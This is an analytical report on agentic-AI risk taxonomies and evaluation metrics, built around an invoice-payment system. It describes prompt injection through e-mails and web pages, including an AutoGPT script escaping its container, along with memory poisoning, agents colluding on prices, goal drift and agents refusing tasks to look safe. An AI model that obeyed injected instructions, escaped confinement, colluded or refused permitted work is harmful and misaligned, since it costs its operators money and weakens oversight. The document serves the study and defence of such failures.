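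Nearly every scheme has a class for the false bank details, probably because security specialists wrote most of the schemes. Often, though, several classes apply. If the company counted every OWASP code that applied, it would count one fraud three times in its annual total. It could avoid this by choosing a main class by a fixed rule, such as where the attack entered, and recording the others as secondary.

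Under the catalogue by Cemri and colleagues, the fraud would look like a careless check by the records agent. That description is accurate but incomplete, and a company that relied on it would improve the check without learning that someone was attacking it. The scheme based on aims has no suitable class for the fraud because all four invoice agents work for the same company and the fraudster isn't an agent.

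The double payment is a more ordinary fault and fits well in the agencies' "structure" class, which includes orchestration errors. ASI08 fits less well because it describes harm that grows as it passes through linked agents, and here a single mistaken repeat caused all the damage. None of OWASP's 17 threats fits. The closest is cascading hallucinations, but no agent invented anything. Raza and colleagues might count the payment as emergent behaviour, but only until someone tests the system with a slow reply.

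Microsoft's grid has no obvious row for an agent that pays twice after a lost reply, and none of the 27 listed failures describes it. The "novel" row is for failures unique to agents, but ordinary payment software can also pay twice in this way. The failure doesn't clearly fit the "existing" row either, which is for failures that occur in other AI systems, because a chatbot that only writes text can't pay anyone.

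The high prices show a different limitation, which is that neither taxonomy's treatment of collusion fits them. Raza and colleagues name a class of risk after collusion, but it covers shared errors, and as the printers see it, their agents are not making any. Sotiropoulos lists collusion as a behavior of rogue agents, but a rogue agent has departed from its intended goal, and these agents are still pursuing theirs.

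T7, which OWASP uses for harmful strategies that agents develop without an attacker, comes closer. OWASP's example is a trading agent that breaks the rules to meet a profit target. The agencies' behaviour class also includes risky outcomes from interactions between agents. Both, however, are best suited to an organisation that wants to stop its own agents from misbehaving. The printers may be content with the result, and the invoice company, which pays the higher prices, runs none of the agents involved, so the incident might never be logged.

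### Problems with the TRiSM review's scheme

Besides their four classes of risk, Raza and colleagues list six threats: abuse of autonomy, persistent memory, agent orchestration, misaligned or exposed goals, misuse of tools, and collusion or drift. They don't explain which threats lead to which classes. Collusion is in both lists, so it is unclear whether they consider it a cause or a result.

Two of the six, persistent memory and orchestration, are features that companies add on purpose rather than threats. A company that listed "persistent memory" in its risk register would still have to decide whether it was worried about poisoning, leakage or outdated information, each of which needs a different control.

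The four classes are based on different criteria. "Adversarial attacks" are defined by who started the problem, "data leakage" by the harm, "collusion" by how the agents influenced each other, and "emergent behaviours" by whether tests predicted the result. A single incident can therefore belong to all four. For example, a hidden instruction could lead two agents to approve each other's decision to release supplier data, in a way that no test had predicted.

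Yet some problems fit none of the scheme's classes. Suppose a configuration error lets the enquiries agent open every supplier's file, and nobody has exploited it yet. No attack, leak, collusion or surprising behaviour has occurred. Raza and colleagues recommend least privilege and mention poor access controls as a cause of leaks, but excess privilege is not a class, so someone working through the scheme could easily overlook the error until it caused harm. The agencies make privilege their first class, and OWASP covers it in both ASI03 and T3.

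Raza and colleagues do suggest controls for each class, such as isolating data to prevent leaks and using agents of different designs to prevent shared errors. The scheme's four broad classes are also easier for a board of directors to discuss than 17 threats.

Raza and colleagues illustrate the risks with five "real-world examples" from deployed or experimental systems, but the works they cite give little support for those examples.

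| Example | What the review describes | What the review cites for it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt leakage in AutoGPT | Secret tokens saved in memory reappear in summaries or logs | A post about hacking AutoGPT and escaping its container; a security company's e-book on prompt injection |
| Collusive failure in ChatDev | Planner, coder and tester agents approve each other's faulty design | A paper by ChatDev's developers; Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* |
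| Attack on a robot swarm | A false assumption leads simulated robots to crowd together | A workshop paper on robot swarms that plan with language models; a study of how well simulations predict swarms' performance |
| Memory poisoning in customer support | Sarcastic feedback in a shared store affects the tone of later replies | A study of planting misinformation in chatbots' memories |
| Drifting system prompts | Agents add to their own instructions until their goals change | *Lost in the Middle*, a study of how language models use long inputs |

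The AutoGPT post covers research by the company Positive Security in which a web page led AutoGPT to run an attacker's script. The script then escaped from its container, the restricted environment meant to confine it. Sotiropoulos uses this research as an example of unexpected code execution. That is a serious weakness, but not a case of secrets leaking from an agent's memory.

*Lost in the Middle* is also a poor match because it tested how well models find information at different positions in a long input, not whether agents rewrite their own instructions. Lee and Tiwari studied malicious text that copies itself from agent to agent, whereas the agents in the ChatDev example approve an unintentional mistake. The review describes the robot swarm as a simulation, so the swarm is not a real-world case either.

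The examples also show how hard the classes are to apply. The "memory poisoning" case seems to have no attacker, so it would fit emergent behaviours better than adversarial attacks, although the study cited for it is about deliberately planting false information. All five stories are plausible, and controlled experiments elsewhere have demonstrated memory poisoning and data leakage. But the stories are best read as illustrations of what could happen, not as records of failures in working systems.

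Raza and colleagues could fix much of the scheme by separating three questions it combines: what started the problem, what weakness let it through, and who suffered what harm. These questions roughly correspond to threat, vulnerability and harm.

| Incident | What started it | What let it through | Who suffered |
|---|---|---|---|
| False bank details | A fraudster's e-mail | An agent could add a bank account to the shared memory | The company, which lost £12,400 |
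| Invoice paid twice | A slow reply | The payment software accepted the same invoice twice | The company, until the supplier returned the money |
| High prices | Instructions to maximise profit | Each agent could see and respond to its rival's prices | Customers, who overpaid |

Every incident now has one entry in each column, and excess privilege belongs in the third even before anyone exploits it. The drawback is that a company has to answer three questions instead of picking one label, and people may still disagree about the answers. For example, an engineer might blame the double payment on the orchestrator not waiting long enough, while an accountant might blame the payment software.

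### One taxonomy or several

A common taxonomy would let organisations compare their experience. If a bank records a fraud as "goal hijack", an insurer a similar one as "behaviour risk", and a retailer a third as "adversarial attack", nobody can easily tell whether such frauds are becoming more common. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present OWASP's ten risks as a shared language for this reason. A common taxonomy would also help customers compare different vendors' security reports.

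A common scheme would also reduce the work of translation. Seven schemes form $7 \times 6 / 2 = 21$ pairs, and each pair needs its own table of equivalents. Translating every scheme into a common one would take only seven tables. But translation can't restore detail missing from the original record. For example, an incident marked only as "existing security" in Microsoft's grid could belong under several of OWASP's codes.

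People use risk taxonomies to make different decisions, which is a reason to have several. A developer reviewing a design can use OWASP's 17 threats because each comes with controls. Microsoft recommends its new classes to red teams as a list of what to test. A manager who has to assign responsibilities may prefer the agencies' five headings, and an engineer investigating a failed run may learn more from the catalogue by Cemri and colleagues. A competition authority would have little use for any of these, but would need to distinguish collusion from miscoordination.

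A single standard could also become outdated or too rigid. Microsoft added seven classes to its taxonomy after 14 months, and describes it as a "threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". If regulators or large customers required companies to report under one fixed list, companies would have a reason to concentrate on the listed risks and neglect the rest. They might neglect faults like the double payment, because it is unglamorous and has no clear class in several of the schemes.

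It would be better to standardise the facts recorded about each incident and let people apply whichever classes they need. The shared record could contain the answers to the three questions above, the agents and tools involved, who operated them, and whether a person approved the action. When Microsoft or OWASP revised a scheme, a company could reclassify its old incidents from this record, whereas if it had kept only the old labels it would have to reopen every investigation.

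Such records take longer to complete, and the first version will sometimes be wrong. Until Calder Print discovers that someone has broken into its mailbox, the invoice company might reasonably record the false bank details as a supplier's mistake. The record should therefore allow "unknown" and keep the date of each correction. Otherwise, a rise in recorded attacks could mean only that investigators had finished more cases.

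## Scores for trust, coordination and tool use

The invoice company can see from incident records what has already gone wrong. Before it lets a new release send money, it would also like to measure how far it can rely on the system. For this, Raza and colleagues propose a trust score, a composite score, and separate scores for how well agents work together and how well they use tools.

### The trust score

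The first is a trustworthiness score:

$$T = \frac{C + R + I}{S}$$

$C$ is credibility (how accurate the agent's outputs are), and $R$ is reliability (how consistent the agent is over time). $I$ is the agent's alignment or rapport with the user, and $S$ is self-orientation (how far the agent puts its own goals ahead of the user's).

The formula has the same form as the "trust equation" of management consulting, which describes why clients trust some advisers more than others. Raza and colleagues compare their $I$ to the $I$ in that equation, which stands for intimacy. But the trust equation is about clients' impressions. A pleasant manner can improve people's impression of an agent without improving its accuracy, so the formula is better suited to measuring trust than trustworthiness.

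It also gives strange results. Suppose all four quantities run from 0 to 1, since the review sets no scale.

| | $C$ | $R$ | $I$ | $S$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate agent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Agent with no credibility | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 15 |

The second agent scores higher even though its outputs have no credibility. Because the numerator is a sum, consistency and rapport can make up for missing accuracy, and dividing by a small $S$ magnifies the total. If $S$ ran from 1 to 2 instead, the same two agents would score 2.0 and about 1.4, and the accurate one would win. Small errors in $S$ also matter. Overestimating the accurate agent's $S$ by 0.05 lowers its score to 9.6, and underestimating it by the same amount raises the score to 16.

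$S$ is also the hardest of the four to observe. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a goal-drift score, which compares an agent's plans and actions with its original instructions and covers both wrong actions and failures to act. A company could count such departures, but the count wouldn't show why they happened. The intake agent served the fraudster's goal rather than one of its own when it saved the false bank account. Its misreading of £1,240 as £12,400 served no one's goal and already lowers $C$. Asking the agent doesn't help either, since GPT-4 denied that it would lead a seller to collude.

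### The composite score

The review's second proposal is a weighted average:

$$M = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k M_k$$

The four components $M_1$ to $M_4$ are trustworthiness, explainability, performance for the user and coordination, each on a common scale. The weights $w_k$ depend on the application. (The trust score would need converting first, because it has no upper limit.)

Suppose the invoice system scores 0.95, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.95. With equal weights it averages 0.75, even though the company can explain hardly any of its payments. A rival system that scores 0.70 on everything comes second. If the company cares more about explanations and gives them a weight of 0.4, with 0.2 for each of the others, the first system drops to 0.64 and the rival ranks first with 0.70.

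Raza and colleagues recognise that a single score can hide a weakness, and recommend publishing its components alongside it. For release decisions, a minimum for each component would be safer than an average. The company would also have to add components for privacy and ModelOps, which are pillars of the framework but have no term in the formula. Without them, a system could leak suppliers' data, or have no way to roll back, and still score well.

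### Component Synergy Score and Tool Utilization Efficacy

Raza and colleagues presented two more specific measures as new in 2025. They described the Component Synergy Score (CSS) as counting or weighting effective interactions between agents, and Tool Utilization Efficacy (TUE) as combining measures of correct and efficient tool use. Both names seem to be older. Al-Refai and colleagues, who give formulas for both measures, credit them to an evaluation framework in a white paper from the company RagaAI, which they date to June 2024.

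The formula for tool use is

$$\text{TUE} = \alpha\,(\text{selection accuracy}) + \beta\,(\text{usage efficiency}) + \gamma\,(\text{call precision})$$

Selection accuracy is how often the agent chooses the most suitable tool, usage efficiency accounts for unnecessary calls, and call precision is whether the details sent to the tool are correct. The user chooses the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

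If the invoice agents make 100 calls, of which 96 use the right tool, 90 are necessary and 98 have the right details, equal weights give a TUE of about 0.95. Suppose one of the two calls with wrong details misspelt a supplier's name in a search, and the other sent £12,400 to a fraudster. Both errors lower the score by the same amount. If the assessor doesn't know that the account is false, the transfer counts as a correct call and the score goes up slightly.

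The *Tool Dexterity Index*, from *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (2025), subtracts points for misuse. An agent gets 1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, and the total is divided by the number of opportunities. But errors of different severity can produce the same score. Over 30 opportunities, an agent with 24 good uses and six misuses scores 0.6, and so does one with 22 good uses and eight ignored tools, even if the misuses were wrong payments and the ignored tools would only have made searches faster.

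For coordination, the formula is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{\text{CCUR} \times \text{WCI}}{1 + \text{CCR}}$$

- CCUR, the cross-component utilisation rate, is the share of agents' shared outputs that other agents successfully take in.
- WCI, the workflow cohesion index, is the inverse of the average delay at handovers, with 1 meaning an immediate transition.
- CCR, the component conflict rate, is the number of duplicated or deadlocked tasks divided by the number of task cycles.

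The definition of WCI doesn't quite work. A delay of two seconds gives 0.5, but a delay of half a second gives 2, which is higher than the score for an immediate response. Measuring the delay in minutes would also change every result. The example below therefore assumes a WCI of 0.8.

In the invoice fraud, the intake agent wrote six entries, including the false account, and the records agent added a note. If other agents used all seven outputs and nothing conflicted, the CSS is $1 \times 0.8 / 1 = 0.80$. Suppose instead that the records agent had rejected the account and the payment had waited for a person. Six of the seven outputs are then used and one of four task cycles is deadlocked, so the score is

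$$\frac{6/7 \times 0.8}{1 + 1/4} \approx 0.55$$

The Component Synergy Score (CSS) measures how smoothly work passes between agents, so a good check lowers the score by interrupting that work. A system therefore scores better when it pays a fraudster than when one of its agents stops the payment. CSS may still help an engineer find delays and duplicated work, but a counterfactual test is a better guide to whether one agent's contribution improved the result.

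Neither Raza and colleagues nor Al-Refai and colleagues give results for CSS or TUE. There seems to be no published test of whether a high score on either one predicts fewer failures.

### Counting events instead

Other measures start from something that either happened or didn't.

| Measure | In the invoice system | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of fraudulent e-mails that lead to a transfer | Attacks that nobody tried |
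| Utility under attack | Share of genuine work finished while attacks arrive | Harm done alongside the work |
| Completion under policy | Share of invoices paid with every required check | Breaches of rules that nobody wrote |
| Time to detect | Days until someone notices a wrong payment | Faults that nobody has found |

These scores are easier to check than self-orientation, but they still need careful definitions. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) notes that "attack success" can mean anything from producing forbidden text to changing an outside system. It recommends separating three levels. In model compromise, hostile content changes what the model writes. In agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action. System impact is a verifiable harmful or unauthorised change. Suppose 100 fraudulent e-mails lead the intake agent to record a false account 40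 times and the payments agent to draft a transfer 25 times, but the bank sends money three times. The attack success rate could be 40%, 25% or 3%. The first two figures help engineers find the weak point, while the finance director needs the third because it measures how often money was sent.

Utility under attack has at least two definitions. In *LLM agents security duality* (2026), it is success at the user's task during an attack. *SafeHarness* (2026) counts a task only if the agent completed it and stayed safe. If the invoice system finishes 80 of 100 attacked tasks but leaks supplier data in 15 of those 80, it scores 80% by the first definition and 65% by the second. The stricter definition is more useful for a company that wants one figure.

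A system can also look safe simply by refusing tasks. In the test set used by *SafeHarness*, an agent that refused all 2,000 tasks would have been right on 63% of them. The researchers therefore marked the tasks that an agent could complete safely, to tell correct refusals from excessive ones.

For unauthorised actions, Al-Refai and colleagues point to Completion Under Policy, a measure from a benchmark for agents that use websites. Agents completed up to 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy, so more than a third of the apparent successes involved a violation. For the invoice company, a correct payment of £12,400 that skipped the clerk would count as a failure, which seems right because the next payment to skip the clerk might be wrong.

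### Why one run is not enough

A system that handles a task correctly 90% of the time will succeed in all of eight independent runs $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of the time. Mehta (2025) reports a similar fall in agents' performance on business tasks, from 60% on a single run to 25% for consistent success over eight runs.

If the runs had been independent, a 60% success rate would have fallen to under 2%. The agents therefore probably succeeded reliably on some tasks and failed repeatedly on others. Rerunning a task helps only when failures are random. If the invoice system shows the same pattern, the company should find the kinds of invoice that always fail and have a person handle them.

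Repetition favours an attacker. An attack that works 5% of the time succeeds at least once in 50 independent attempts with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

To keep that chance below 5%, the company would need to hold the attack success rate to about 0.1% per attempt. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take roughly 2,900 test attacks with no successes.

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker can learn from failures, which makes later attempts more dangerous than the formula assumes. But if an e-mail fails because the payment software always blocks new accounts, sending it 50 times achieves nothing. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tests this more realistically by generating new attacks during the test against an agent that starts each session afresh. Across 945 contests, it found reproducible weaknesses that were specific to particular scenarios. A company should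 therefore report results for each kind of attack, along with the number of attempts and whether the attacker could adapt.

### Testing the whole system

Researchers now have many tests for whole groups of agents. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent security, found 44 works that mainly evaluate it. Twenty of them examined full records of what happened, 20 examined participants' messages or actions, and four examined only outcomes or final outputs. Only 16 of the 42 works that tested an attack or failure also tested a defence, so these works are more useful for finding weaknesses than for helping a company choose a remedy.

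*MADBench* (2026) tests groups of agents that debate a question before answering. It uses 100 questions that require looking up facts and 100 that require several steps of reasoning. Each attacked run follows the same procedure as a clean run except for the attack. The benchmark also runs a single agent under four of its six families of attack, to test whether debate reduces or increases the damage. For example, if an attack lowered a single agent's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the group's by only 10, debate would have halved the loss. The other two families target coordination and the orchestrator, so they apply only to the group.

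Unlike debating agents, which mostly produce answers, the invoice agents change records and move money. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) is closer to this kind of work. Its 35 tasks cover eight areas, including manipulation between agents, identity spoofing and oversharing of trusted data. Every task has a written security policy, working tools and records that the agents can alter, and a program checks whether the agents broke the policy. But each area has only about four tasks, so one unusual task can change an area's result considerably.

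Messages between agents leaked data far more often than final answers did in AgentLeak, the benchmark by El Yagoubi and colleagues, which shows what such tests can add. *MAS-Guard* (2026) uses AgentLeak with three other multi-agent benchmarks and two single-agent ones to test a defence. It also measures how well the agents do ordinary work, to check that the defence doesn't make them much less useful. The invoice company could use this approach, but it would need its own tasks, because none of these benchmarks contains its supplier files or its £10,000 rule.

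### Evidence for TRiSM as a whole

No study appears to compare organisations' deployments with and without a TRiSM programme. The closest is Kearns's experiment on one application that writes medical reports, in which a redesign along TRiSM lines made attacks less successful.

Pooling the two kinds of attack that Kearns ran on both versions, the success rate fell from 36.5% to 17.5%. That average has the same fault as the composite score. For attacks with aims outside the report, such as disclosing data or misusing tools, success fell from 21.7% to 2.5%, and no attack obtained a patient's record. But attempts to change the diagnosis through the application's data fields succeeded 76.7% of the time before and 73.3% after. (Kearns grouped the attacks by aim only after seeing the results.)

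The cause of the improvement is also hard to identify. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked before. A filter on incoming text accounted for at most six of these, and a list of permitted tools for another six. The other 31 can't be traced to a single control. The old version used one agent and the new one several, so part of the gain may come from dividing the work. The test didn't include a well-protected single agent for comparison. Each attack ran once per model and version, and the person who designed the defences also wrote and scored the attacks.

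The experiment also covers only part of TRiSM. Kearns uses five principles (governance, trustworthiness, fairness, reliability and data protection), which differ from the pillars in the review. The study did not measure the effect of the controls listed under trustworthiness, or of keeping versions of each agent. It did not follow an organisation over time, when staff change, approvals become routine and models are replaced.

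A study of real deployments would have to account for better logging, which can raise the number of recorded incidents even when the system improves. Suppose a company makes ten wrong payments in the year before it adopts TRiSM and notices four. The next year it makes six and, because its logs are better, notices five. Researchers could correct for this by planting the same known faults in a test copy of the system in both years and counting how many cause a wrong payment. Comparing departments that adopt TRiSM at different times would help separate its effect from that of better models.
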